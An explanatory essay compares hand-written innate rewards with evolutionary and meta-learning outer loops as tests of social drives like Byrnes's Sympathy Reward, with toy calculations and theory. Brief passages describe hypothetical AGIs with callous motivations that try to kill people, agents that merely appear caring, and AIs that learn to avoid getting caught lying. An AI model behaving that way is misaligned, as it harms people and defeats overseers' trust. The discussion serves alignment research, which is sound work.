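# Testing innate reward specifications: learning within one lifetime versus selection across many

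## Innate rewards, lifetime learning and selection across lifetimes

An innate reward specification is a fixed rule, present from the start of an agent's life, that determines which situations are rewarding or aversive. In humans, the rule plausibly includes "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good". Some researchers think it also has social parts, that much of human compassion and norm-following develops from them, and that someone could write these parts down and give them to an artificial learner. If they are right, a learner that starts with the rule but no knowledge should develop the social behaviour after living among others for a while.

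Researchers can test an innate reward specification in simulation in two ways. They can write the reward by hand and watch an agent learn within one lifetime, or they can run many lifetimes and let a search, such as simulated evolution, adjust what each new agent starts with. Both methods can produce agents that help each other. In the first, this shows that agents can learn to help from the reward they were given, while in the second it shows that the search can find starting points that lead to helping.

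### Reinforcement learning

The proposal borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. At each step the agent is in some state (roughly, its situation), takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows its policy, with later rewards usually counting for less:

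V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state s, with γ between 0 and 1.

Learning changes the policy and the value estimates so that the agent collects more reward, but it does not change the reward rule. The same learning algorithm can therefore become good at chess or Go, depending on which game the programmer rewards it for winning.

"Reward" here means a signal inside the agent. Cheese is not a reward in this sense, though eating it will probably set off reward signals in a hungry mouse.

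### A learner and its steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, has developed one such proposal in some detail. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), part of an online series on the safety of brain-like AI, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

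The division rests on the concept of learning from scratch, which Byrnes sets out in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026). A system learns from scratch if its early outputs are useless to the organism and become useful only through experience. The standard example is a neural network whose weights (connection strengths) start out random. The hypothesis is that the whole Learning Subsystem works this way, which is a contested claim about real brains.

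Learning from scratch is compatible with a lot of innate structure. On Byrnes's account, the genome still supplies the learning rule, the rule for turning what the system has learned into outputs, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as learning rates. The cortex would still count as learning from scratch even if 50,000 patches of it each used a different learning algorithm. The learning also doesn't have to be about the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. The bird learns to sing by trial and error, and most people would rightly call the resulting song innate.

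The Steering Subsystem does not learn from scratch. It can trigger behavior directly, as in mice, which apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead and makes them run away without learning to. It also sends training signals, including reward, to the Learning Subsystem. These signals are Byrnes's main explanation for why squirrels and humans learn different things with broadly similar learning machinery. In a deliberately oversimplified version, the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human brainstem rewards high social status.

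Rewarding survival and reproduction directly would not work well because those signals come too late, according to an essay on Byrnes's theory in the magazine *Asterisk*. An animal cannot learn from its own death, so evolution needs intermediate rewards for things like food, warmth, play and company, which an animal can get early and often.

Rewards of this kind are also distinct from goals. In Byrnes's scheme, "I want to get out of debt" is a learned desire, not something built into the brainstem. The concept came to seem good because it was active just before reward arrived, and the desire lasts only as long as the concept keeps predicting reward. A test of an innate reward therefore has to check which desires the agent ends up with after a lifetime of learning, not just whether it "wants" what the rule describes.

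### Sympathy Reward

A social drive is a part of the innate reward that depends on other agents. Byrnes's best-developed example is Sympathy Reward, the subject of *Social drives 1* (2025). It makes a person feel good when their friends and the people they admire seem to feel good, and bad when those people seem to feel bad. Thinking about their pleasure or suffering is enough to trigger it.

The proposed machinery is in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Byrnes describes it in words and diagrams, but it comes to roughly this product:

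reward = g × a × f × p

Here g is 1 when the brain registers that it is thinking about another member of its species and 0 otherwise. Momentary arousal, a, tracks how much seems to be at stake. The sign of f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and p is how pleased or displeased the other person seems. When f is negative, the same circuit produces spite. When the other person is thinking about *me*, the circuit produces what Byrnes calls Approval Reward, a drive to be liked and admired.

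The term p is awkward because the Steering Subsystem has no concept of a colleague or an insult, and the genome can't specify in advance which patterns in the cortex will represent such things. Byrnes proposes a small predictor that learns, from the agent's own life, which of its internal patterns go with its own pleasure and displeasure. When the agent turns to look at someone else, attention to its own body briefly drops, and the steering circuitry treats the predictor's output as information about the other person. A simulation can skip these steps because the programmer can read the other agent's distress directly from the program's memory. This makes the experiment easier but leaves the hardest part of the proposal untested.

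Byrnes calls the specific circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best", and the 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still has "a sketch" in its title. A sympathetic essayist in *Asterisk* writes that the theory's details are far from validated.

Even if the circuit is right, it isn't obvious what behaviour it produces. Sympathy Reward makes another's suffering unpleasant, and helping is one way to relieve that feeling. Byrnes points out that looking away is another, as is starting to see the sufferer as an enemy, unimportant, or secretly fine.

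A toy calculation shows how much depends on the exact wording of the rule. Suppose an agent has 100 steps to live and can see a distressed companion. The rule is "−1 for every step in which you see distress", and helping takes five steps, each with an extra effort penalty of 0.2.

| What the agent does | Total reward if only distress counts | Total if seeing the companion content also earns +1 a step |
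| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays and watches | −100 | −100 |
| Helps, then stays nearby | −6 | +89 |
| Turns away after one step | −1 | −1 |

A good learner turns away under the first rule and helps under the second. Both rules are fair one-line summaries of "sympathy". A third version, in which just remembering distress also hurts the agent, would change the bottom row again.

Byrnes thinks that people often pay attention to suffering friends partly because other drives, including Approval Reward, motivate them to. So if agents with only Sympathy Reward learned to look away, that would not be strong evidence against the full proposal, and it might even slightly support it.

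### The two setups

The direct test fixes the reward by hand and runs one long life.

```
(a) Fixed reward, random starting weights, one life

R       = reward rule written by hand
weights = random
for each step of the life:
    action  = policy(weights, state)
    world moves on to new_state
    reward  = R(state, action, new_state)
    weights = learning_rule(weights, state, action,
                            reward, new_state)
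    state   = new_state
compare behaviour early and late in life
```

The last line matters because an agent that learns from scratch should be incompetent early on. If an agent helps its companions from the first step, that behavior came from something other than learning.

The alternative wraps an outer loop around many such lives.

```
(b) Outer loop around many lives

genomes = a varied starting population
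for each generation:
    for each genome:
        agent = build(genome)
        run one life, with learning as in (a)
        score = fitness(that life)
    genomes = altered copies of the best scorers
compare late generations with early ones,
    both at birth and after learning
```

Evolution and meta-learning are both kinds of outer loop, and learning within a lifetime is the inner loop. Meta-learning optimises a learner over many tasks or lifetimes so that it does better in new ones, often using gradient descent instead of evolution's copying and mutation.

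Setup (b) has two scores. The agent learns from its reward, and the outer loop selects on fitness, which might be the number of surviving offspring. An agent can score high on reward and very low on fitness. For example, an agent that gets a lot of reward from sitting in the sun could accumulate high reward over its lifetime and leave no descendants.

The words "inner" and "outer" cause some confusion in this literature. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes uses "outer algorithm" for whatever does the searching, so when a program learns to play Pac-Man, the *learning algorithm* is the outer one and the trained player is the inner one. In setup (b), the same learning algorithm is the inner loop. Byrnes's preferred analogy in that essay avoids this problem. It describes setup (a), with the genome corresponding to the source code, a lifetime of learning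 to a training run, and the adult to the trained agent. Evolution's only counterpart is the engineers who wrote the code.

### What an outer loop can tune

Readers learn little from the statement "We evolved the agents" unless they know what the search could change. The search could change five main things, and helping could arise through any of them.

| What the search changes | What this covers | How agents might come to help |
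| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward terms | Which situations feel good or bad, and how strongly | Newborns are useless, but a stronger drive teaches them to help |
| Starting weights | Connection strengths at birth | Newborns already approach a crying companion, whatever they find rewarding |
| Architecture | Which parts of the network exist and connect | A short path from distress sounds to movement makes helping easy to discover |
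| Learning rule | How experience alters each connection | Connections useful for helping change quickly and others barely move |
| Environment | What the agent meets during its life | Lives come to contain situations in which helping pays |

Engineers already automate several of these. *AutoML-Zero* (Real and Liang, 2020) describes neural architecture search, which assembles networks from complex layers that people designed. The project goes further by evolving the code of the learning algorithm.

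Only inherited starting weights directly contradict learning from scratch. Byrnes's definition allows innate architectures and learning rules, so a search could tune those and still start every newborn with a random network. But the distinction blurs if the search sets a separate learning coefficient for every connection. The learning rule then contains as many inherited numbers as a full set of starting weights, and it could push a random network towards one particular behaviour with very little experience.

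Byrnes makes a different distinction, between a search that adjusts a few legible settings in a learner that people wrote and a search that designs the learner and reward together, leaving a black box in which the two are hard to separate. Byrnes expects AI developers to write both the learner and the reward by hand, mainly for engineering reasons. Whatever developers do, an experimenter testing an innate reward needs to know whether the reward or the learner produced the result, and the second kind of search makes that hard to tell.

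### Three questions

If a simulation ends with agents that help each other, someone might take that as an answer to any of three questions: whether *this* reward produces the behaviour, whether *any* reward can produce it, and whether evolution would have found that reward.

Setup (a) is the natural test of whether this reward produces the behaviour, but the result holds only for the learner and world tested. Similarly, Byrnes argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that human social instincts have always operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, and that the same drives might not produce the same behaviour elsewhere.

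One success in setup (a) is enough to show that some reward can produce the behaviour, at least for that learner and world, but one failure shows very little because another reward rule might work. Setup (b) can help if the outer loop tunes only the reward terms and every newborn gets fresh random weights, because the search then tries thousands of rules. A long search that finds nothing makes it more likely that no reward can produce the behaviour, but doesn't prove it.

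*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks, no reward based only on the current situation and action works. It also gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether such a reward exists for a given task and environment.

A memoryless reward can fail to express even a simple task. For example, an agent walking through a series of corridors may be required to keep always left or always right, but not to mix the two. If a memoryless reward makes both conventions optimal, going left and going right must be worth the same in every corridor, since each belongs to an optimal policy. An agent that switches sides at random is then also optimal, so the reward does not rule out mixing. Including the agent's first choice of side in the state fixes this problem. These results concern which policy is best under a reward, and a real learner could still fail to find that policy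 within one lifetime.

Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) suggests that human social instincts look like an "existence proof" that rewards can produce agents which aren't ruthless. This argument is reasonable if human kindness comes from an innate reward plus learning from scratch. But if some of that kindness comes from inherited wiring in the learner, the human example shows only that the reward and the wiring together can produce such agents.

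Testing whether evolution would have found the reward requires setup (b) with reward terms that can change and a fitness score that counts something like survival or offspring. If the score counts helping directly, the experimenter has already decided that helping is favoured, and the run shows only that the search can find a way to produce it. Even a well-designed run is evidence only about its own simulated ecology, and applying the result to human ancestors requires further argument.

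The answers can differ for the same reward. Byrnes notes that a programmer could install a drive to increase a company's bank balance, which no animal has ever had. The fact that evolution never produced that drive is no evidence about what an agent with it would do. It is probably easier to make the reverse mistake and assume that a behavior produced by selection was learned from the reward. If an outer loop tunes the reward terms and the starting weights together, and many agents in its late generations help others, they may have learned to help through a social drive, or their starting weights may make them help from birth without any learning from the reward.

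## The engineering case for and against writing the reward by hand

Writing the reward by hand requires people to work out what it should be, while selection requires them to simulate many lifetimes and then work out what the search has built. Byrnes has argued for writing the reward by hand since 2021, mostly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Only some of his reasons also apply to a small simulation that tests a theory of social behaviour.

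He expects people to write both the learning algorithm and the reward function, an approach he calls "genome = ML code" (ML is machine learning). In the rival approach, which he calls "evolution from scratch", a search designs both. His main reason for expecting people to write them is that machine learning already works that way. In a typical reinforcement learning paper, people designed the learning algorithm and the reward function, and an automated search chose a few settings at most.

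Byrnes also appeals to older inventions in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Engineers who wanted a wing-flapping machine studied animals and aerodynamics and then tinkered, rather than breeding generations of body plans. A commenter on the essay objected that machine learning differs from aircraft design because it already gets most of its results from training runs, which are enormous automated searches. Byrnes largely accepted this, and the precedent does seem weak.

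### What a lifetime costs

An outer loop has to run each life before scoring it. In the same essay, Byrnes guesses that an early AGI would need at least weeks or months of real time, and perhaps more than a year, to build a common-sense picture of the world from scratch. At one month per life, a thousand generations take 83 years. Extra computers allow more lives per generation, but the generations still have to run one after another. Byrnes thinks programmers wouldn't wait that long. He expects them to inspect each run, guess what went wrong and try small fixes, using any automated search only to adjust a few settings.

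Humans learn far faster than they evolve. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope assumes two brain updates per second and a 20-year generation, which gives about 1.2 billion brain updates for each evolutionary update. He calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns passes into culture, culture still moves about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

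These numbers are about the accumulation of knowledge, and a reward specification might need far less information than a lifetime's knowledge. In Byrnes's own crude summary of his model, evolution mostly builds motivations and within-lifetime learning mostly builds intelligence. So a search could be far too slow to produce a physicist's knowledge but still fast enough to produce a drive that makes company pleasant.

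The computing time an evolutionary search needs also depends on what kind of life it has to simulate. If a simulated creature lives for one minute of computer time, a thousand generations take about 17 hours. Computing time is therefore a strong argument against evolving an AGI but a weak one against evolving creatures in a small artificial world. But a one-minute life may leave little to learn, so a reward that works there may not work in a learner that has to make sense of friendship or insults.

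The search can save time by keeping an agent's knowledge when it changes the rest of the agent's design. Byrnes considers this plausible for AGI development. It would spoil a test of an innate reward, though, because the "newborn" would start with knowledge that an earlier agent acquired, possibly under a different reward.

Byrnes also argues that an agent built by search would run more slowly than one written by hand. If the search has to build the agent out of matrix multiplications and the agent needs to sort a list, the search may find a way to do it, but ordinary sorting code would run much faster. Byrnes expects the penalty to reach several orders of magnitude for a complicated learner. A commenter expected well under a factor of ten, since designers can pick an architecture that suits their hardware. Nobody in the exchange measured the penalty. Its size matters little to which reward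 produces helping, since an agent can run slowly and still help others.

### 385 bits

Byrnes also tries to measure how much design work outer loops have done so far. His example is the Evolved Transformer, a 2019 project in which David So and colleagues used evolutionary search to improve the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. They described their search space as large, but by Byrnes's count, picking one design from it yields only 385 bits of information. That is enough to single out one possibility among roughly 10¹¹⁶, yet the winning design fits in one readable diagram. The weights of a trained network can hold millions or billions of bits, and the code that people wrote for operations like matrix multiplication also holds far more than 385.

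AutoML-Zero relied more on search than any other project Byrnes knew of. He says the search effectively contributed 16 lines of code, which the researchers had no trouble understanding.

Both examples support his claim that people did most of the design, but a search with a small budget of bits could still have a large influence on what an agent wants. If a designer has written a list of possible drives and left their strengths open, 384 bits are enough to set 48 strengths at 8 bits each. In the Sympathy Reward formula, changing the one bit that sets the sign of *f* would turn sympathy into spite.

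This is important because Byrnes concedes this role to the outer loop. He thinks future programmers may well use automated search to set learning rates, details of the architecture and the relative strengths of innate drives. They may not, since the largest language model runs are too expensive to repeat with different settings, and developers extrapolate from smaller models instead. His concession is modest if the question is who designed the software, but large if the question is where the agent's kindness came from.

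### Is a reward more like a learning algorithm or an image classifier?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that, as a general rule, automated search suits the design of programs that run quickly and are very complicated. An image classifier meets both conditions, since it runs in a fraction of a second and no person could write down everything it needs to know about how trucks look. A learning algorithm meets neither, since it can take weeks to run and, in his view, rests on a few simple principles.

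It isn't obvious whether a social reward is better written by hand. Computing the reward at one step takes little compute, but finding out what behaviour it leads to takes a whole lifetime. Nobody knows how complicated the reward has to be. In an exchange with Jacob Cannell, a writer on brain-inspired AI, Byrnes allowed that the one to three most important innate reactions might reproduce the most salient parts of human social life, with perhaps 500 others adding subtleties. He leaned towards a more complicated set of reactions, partly because he thinks the brainstem has dedicated circuits for things like eye contact and disgust. Cannell thought the innate set was smaller and that learning built more on top of it. For example, he described revenge as planning while angry, with no separate drive for it.

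Writing the reward by hand looks feasible if Cannell is right. But if the 500 minor reactions are essential, the reward is more like the image classifier, and search becomes much more attractive.

A programmer can also avoid writing every line of the reward by hand without evolving anything. Byrnes suggests putting a trained image classifier inside the reward code, much as the human brainstem seems to have innate detectors for faces and snakes. The programmer would still decide what happens when the classifier finds a face. Byrnes is more doubtful about having people press a reward button. People can punish an AI for lying only when they catch it, so in practice they punish it for getting caught.

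### Legibility and control

In his 2021 essay against the evolution analogy, Byrnes wrote that he had no idea which development path would make safe AGI easier. He later came to favour "genome = ML code" on safety grounds.

One advantage of writing the learner and reward by hand is legibility. The agent's learned picture of the world is still a huge mass of numbers that people struggle to interpret, but they know which part of the program holds that picture, which part estimates value and which part computes reward. If the whole agent evolved from scratch, they would probably not find those parts. Handwritten rewards also make some experiments easier. An experimenter can delete a sympathy term to see whether helping disappears, but if evolution has spread the same function across a tangled network, there may be no separate term to delete.

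The other reason to write the reward by hand is control. People who write the Steering Subsystem's code decide how it works and can watch what it is doing as the agent runs. Byrnes treats human social instincts as a starting point for AGI motivation in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, but designers can choose which instincts to keep and edit them. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* tries to explain the human desire to be liked and admired, though he says he doesn't necessarily want an AGI to seek status. He argues for an innate drive of this kind partly on evolutionary grounds, since people tend to defer to and help those they like. Designers can therefore take hints from human evolution without running an evolutionary search.

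But writing the reward by hand helps only if someone knows what to write. A programmer who controls the code may still not get the intended behaviour, as the agent that turns away from its distressed companion shows. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the drives a programmer could write into three categories: drives like curiosity, other human drives such as kindness to friends, and everything else, such as a drive to predict stock prices. He thinks AIs will end up with radically non-human and dangerous motivations unless people work to prevent it.

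*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) states that future programmers will have a "reward function slot" in their source code, that the wrong contents will make the AGI callously indifferent to people, and that no one knows what the right contents are. This lack of knowledge is probably the best argument for trying to find the reward function by search.

### A learning rule that people did not design

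The 2021 essay also claimed that people had directly invented, understood and programmed every learning algorithm its readers had heard of, and that automated search had discovered none of them. Commenters offered counterexamples. In one, a 2021 project by John Co-Reyes and colleagues, a search over loss functions (formulas for the error that learning tries to reduce) arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method that updates each value estimate using the next one. Byrnes replied that the researchers had deliberately built a search space that contained this method. He estimated that the search supplied at most 104 bits, while people wrote the thousands of lines of code around the result.

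That reply is harder to make about work Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025. The researchers ran a population of agents in many different environments, including Atari games. A second neural network, the meta-network, determined how each agent changed its policy and predictions after each stretch of experience. An outer loop then adjusted the meta-network to raise the agents' scores. The agents also made some predictions whose meaning the researchers had left open, and these acquired uses during the search. The resulting learning rule beat the best human-designed rules on the Atari benchmark and also did well on benchmarks that had not been used to discover it.

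So Byrnes's historical claim no longer holds. He supported it in the same essay by saying that more radical attempts to design learners by machine had not, as far as he knew, led to state-of-the-art results, which is also no longer true. The DeepMind rule is a trained network rather than a handful of readable settings.

A narrower version of his view still holds. People designed the agents' architecture, the form of the meta-network and the method that trained it. More importantly for innate rewards, people also specified the reward, which was the game score. The result shows that a machine can discover *how* to learn from a reward, but it is little evidence about whether a machine can discover what should be rewarding.

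A handwritten reward can also be combined with a learner that came from a search, which falls between Byrnes's two scenarios. Such an agent would pass a quick inspection, since anyone could read its reward. But if the search had tuned the learning rule in worlds where helping was advantageous, the agent might learn to help unusually easily, and it would be wrong to attribute the result to the handwritten reward. A rule tuned on Atari is less worrying, though not neutral in every respect.

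A learner written by a machine isn't always opaque. If a language model writes a new learning rule as ordinary, commented code, people can read and change it much as if a colleague had written it. Byrnes's legibility argument is about the form of the result, and it applies fully only to searches that produce a large set of weights.

### The case for searching

Evolution is the only process known to have produced social instincts. It did so without understanding them, so people who don't understand them either might reasonably want to copy the process. Byrnes agrees that if writing the source code by hand would take hundreds of years, evolution from scratch would win by default, however much computation it took. He rejects that timeline because he thinks neuroscience and AI research are making good progress. His confidence seems better founded for the learning algorithm, where researchers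 have decades of working examples, than for the social part of the reward, where they have a few sketches.

There may also be many reward terms left to find, since according to Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, many of the internal reward signals that evolution built do not yet have names. A designer will have trouble writing down a term that nobody has identified, but a search can find one if it improves the score. Researchers try to exploit this in experiments that evolve social rewards.

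Artificial-life researchers made the general argument decades ago. *Evolutionary emergence* holds that emergence is necessary for intelligent behaviour "beyond our manual design capability". It also describes Craig Reynolds's work on simulated agents that played tag. In his earlier experiments, Reynolds had to design one controller by hand to evolve another. When he let the agents evolve against each other, he no longer needed the hand-designed controller, because each agent's opponents supplied the challenge.

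Byrnes cites DeepMind's Melting Pot as a likely product of the idea that agents who need to cooperate will evolve nice instincts. But the stated purpose of Melting Pot, a suite of tests for multi-agent reinforcement learning, is to measure whether trained agents can cope with new social situations, including unfamiliar partners. The team filled the test scenarios with other trained agents, which saved them from writing each situation by hand. This procedure doesn't require a search over innate rewards. Members of the team have elsewhere made an argument closer to the intuition Byrnes describes. They argue that interactions between agents keep creating new things to learn, as they did in biological and cultural evolution, and that artificial societies might do the same. They also say that current multi-agent algorithms still fail to produce this compounding innovation.

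Cannell's proposal is more directly about alignment. *LOVE in a Simbox* (2022) recommends improving on the brain's mechanisms for empathy and altruism and testing the results in "simboxes", closed simulated worlds whose inhabitants don't know they are in a simulation. Developers could watch how agents treat each other when they have power, discard the designs that behave badly and revise the rest. This combines the two approaches, because people propose the mechanism and repeated trials select among versions of it. A commenter on Byrnes's series suggested something similar, varying the parameters of a simulated steering system and observing the resulting spread of behaviour, since nobody can run that experiment on people.

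### Evolving kindness in a simulated society

Byrnes has three responses to the idea of growing human-like social instincts by evolving AGIs that need to cooperate.

He first argues that social life leads to very different instincts in different species. Chimpanzees, bonobos, wolves and humans are all intensely social, but chimpanzees and wolves are much quicker to react with aggression. The outcome seems to be sensitive to who has power over whom in the group, and several outcomes may be stable, so an experimenter would struggle to get the right one by adjusting a virtual world. Olive and hamadryas baboons, for example, separated about 300,000 years ago and still interbreed in Ethiopia. Among the hybrids, females that look more like hamadryas readily let males herd them, while those that look more like olive baboons strongly resist.

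If Anyone Builds It's *Human Values Are Contingent* makes the same kind of argument about people, describing friendship as a distant echo of the need for allies in a tribe. There is some disagreement about how contingent human values are. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) explores how competition among many agents might lead to values that people would recognise. Millidge argues that limited energy pushes agents to specialise, and that when one type becomes common, others gain by evolving to counter it, which helps preserve variety. In *when does competition lead to recognisable values*, a discussion of the talk, one commenter replies that evolution could have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Another thinks that many human drives are useful because they stabilise cooperation,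 but that evolution could have implemented them differently.

An experimenter has an advantage over nature in being able to choose the selection criterion. *The Selfish Machine* responds to Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour selfish AI. It compares human choice among AIs to domestication, in which breeders may favour docility and non-aggression, and finds it unclear that selfish traits would win. That weakens Byrnes's first response somewhat, because a breeder can keep adjusting the selection. But a breeder selects on visible behaviour, and an agent that helps because it benefits from helping looks the same as one that cares, for as long as the benefit lasts.

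Byrnes's second response is that the agents would evolve to be kind to *each other*, and this kindness might not extend to people. Human compassion is similarly selective, since people feel it for their friends and also run factory farms. An evolved reward would probably contain rough cues for recognising a fellow agent, but he thinks it is impossible to say in advance whether humans would match those cues, count as outsiders, or not register socially at all.

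Cannell objected that if the agents grew up among realistic simulated humans, it would be strange for their concern not to transfer to real ones, given how easily people see minds in animals and even objects. This seems plausible for recognizing that humans have minds, but the agents might still misunderstand what humans feel. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI can't work out that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining its own toe, because it has no toes. An agent that judges others' feelings by imagining its own could be accurate about simulated agents with identical bodies and badly wrong about people. The transfer problem doesn't arise in an experiment that only tests whether a reward makes simulated agents help each other.

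The third response is that human social instincts aren't especially good. Evolution gave people jealousy, spite and bloodlust along with compassion, and a faithful rerun might reproduce all of them. That could please a researcher who wants to explain human nature, but not one who wants a safe AGI. Byrnes used to include an evolutionary claim about sociopathy in this argument, but he deleted it in January 2026 because he no longer believed it. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that claim.

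### A search space with no good answer

In February 2026 Byrnes also warned that every point in the space an outer loop searches might produce a callous AGI that tries to kill people. Somebody has to define that space, for example with one dimension for each adjustable setting of the learner and the reward. He thinks the space could very easily contain no good options, because he believes a good outcome needs a highly unorthodox kind of reward function, which an ordinary list of adjustable settings may not include.

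A small example makes the problem concrete. Suppose the search can vary only the three weights in this reward:

reward = w₁ × food + w₂ × warmth − w₃ × own pain

If the reward has no term for another agent's distress, no choice of weights can make that distress unpleasant in itself. If companions share food with those who help them, the search may still produce agents that help and score very well, but these agents help for the food. If the food stops coming, they have no reason to continue. More generations of searching won't fix this, because the search space doesn't include the missing term.

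Adding a fourth term for a companion's distress would allow the search to find sympathy, but a person would already have supplied the important idea, and the search would only set the term's weight. The alternative is to search over rewards written as free-form programs or networks, which could in principle contain terms that nobody thought of. That space is more likely to contain a good reward, but good rewards are rarer within it, and the one selected is harder to interpret.

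A person who picks weights for the same three terms by hand will fail too, so the warning is not an argument that handwriting the reward will succeed. Byrnes concludes that even people who use outer loops will have to do much of the safety work in the "genome = ML code" way, by thinking about what kinds of reward could work. Similarly, if a simulation finds no sympathetic agents, its designers would need to show that at least one setting the search could reach would have produced them before treating the result as evidence against innate social rewards. They could do this by writing such a reward by hand and checking that an agent learns to help from it.

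## What selection across lifetimes writes into a learner, in theory

Even if a search space contains a good social reward, an outer loop may produce helpful agents without using it, by changing something else that the agents inherit.

What an agent does as an adult depends on four things:

B = F(R, w₀, ℓ, E)

B is adult behaviour, the actions the agent takes in each situation after a lifetime of learning. R is the innate reward, w₀ the starting weights, ℓ the learning rule (which here includes the architecture) and E the environment the agent grew up in. F is the whole process of living and learning, and usually nobody can work it out without running the life. Because chance affects the outcome, B is a set of probabilities.

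A test of a handwritten reward fixes R and ℓ and draws w₀ at random, while an outer loop changes some of R, w₀ and ℓ. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write much the same relation as φ = f_θ(D), where θ is everything the outer loop tunes, D is everything the agent experiences in its lifetime, and φ is the policy it ends up with. In their basic formulation, the outer loop can't change the reward because it is part of the task, not θ.

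### Scoring behaviour does not favour the reward

If the outer loop scores only adult behaviour, two genomes that lead to the same behaviour get the same score. For example, an agent that learned to help because others' distress upsets it gets the same score as an agent that inherited the habit of helping. Inherited behaviour can also protect a faulty innate reward from selection, an effect that the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman called shielding.

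Where the improvement ends up depends on what is easiest for the search to change. Suppose the search changes each inherited number in proportion to its effect on helping, and there is one reward coefficient with an effect of 1 and 10,000 starting weights with an effect of 0.1 each. A number's contribution to the improvement is its effect squared, because the effect determines both how far the number moves and how much each unit of movement helps. The reward coefficient contributes 1 and the weights contribute 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, so about 99% of the improvement goes into the weights. If the reward coefficient had an effect of 20, it would contribute 400, or 80% of the improvement. The split depends on these invented effects, and the score is the same either way.

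In one special case, a reward and a set of starting values are exactly interchangeable. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied agents that learn Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. A designer can assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent an extra reward whenever it moves from s to s′:

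F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here F is only the extra reward, not the F in the behaviour equation. Wiewiora compared an agent that receives this extra reward with one that doesn't but starts with Q-values higher by Φ(s) in every state. Given the same experiences, both agents always make identical updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, as in most standard methods.

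For example, suppose being near a distressed companion has a potential of 10 and being elsewhere has a potential of 0, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5. The first agent approaches the companion and receives 9 in extra reward, so its estimate for approaching rises from 0 to 4.5. The second agent receives no extra reward for approaching, but it arrives in a state it already values at 10. It discounts this value to 9, so its estimate also rises from 0 to 4.5.

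Both agents behave randomly at birth, because the second agent's bonus is the same for every action in a given state. So an agent can be incompetent at birth, like a learner from scratch, and still have inherited values that steer what it learns.

The equivalence covers only a narrow class of rewards. Potential-based rewards guide learning but don't change which policy is best, so they can't represent a drive that makes helping worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions unrealistically strict, and notes that some shaping rewards provably speed up learners that build a model of their world. Where the equivalence doesn't hold, the reward and the starting values can interact, and it may then make no sense to ask what share of the behaviour came from each. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward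 Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whether agents in a simple grid world could use an extra reward depended on their starting Q-values.

If the search can redesign the whole learner, the learner's behaviour is almost no evidence of its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward plus a planner that turns the reward into a policy. They prove that any reward is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. An agent that helps might therefore like helping, have no preferences at all, or hate helping and reliably choose whatever it likes least. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve this, because some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest. An experimenter can read the reward in the program,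 but a score based on behaviour doesn't include that information.

Two changes to the scoring can break the tie. If the outer loop scores each genome in many environments, an inherited habit that works in only one of them will score worse than learning. But this favours learning in general, and the agent could be learning from food or from a social drive. The outer loop can also score the whole life instead of just its end, which favours behaviour present at birth because an agent loses points while it is still learning.

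### How much a search can write

Suppose an outer loop creates N random newborns, runs each through a lifetime and keeps the best one. Specifying one of N candidates takes log₂ N bits, so the choice supplies at most that many, or about 10 bits when N = 1,000.

This limits how far selection can move the result from what random generation produces. If a random newborn has some trait with probability p, the best of N newborns has it with probability at most N × p. For example, if one random network in a million helps others from birth, the best of 1,000 will do so at most 0.1% of the time.

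*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves a slightly tighter bound for language models that generate n answers and keep the highest-scoring one. On a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, selection shifts the output by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 8.5 bits for n = 1,000. The shift can be much smaller. If there are only two possible answers and they are equally likely, it never exceeds one bit, however many samples the model draws.

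So a single round of selection among 1,000 random networks can't encode a detailed social program in a million weights. If the winner has complicated social behavior as an adult, most of that detail must have come from learning during its lifetime or from what the designers built in.

Ten bits can still have a large influence, since setting the sign of a sympathy term takes only one bit. The bound also doesn't determine whether the bits go into the reward, the starting weights or the learning rule.

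The bits also add up over generations. A thousand rounds of choosing the best of 1,000 could supply up to about 10,000 bits. And the log₂ N limit applies only to a search that uses only the identity of the winner. A search that uses the full ranking of 1,000 candidates could in principle get up to log₂(1,000!), or about 8,500 bits, from one generation.

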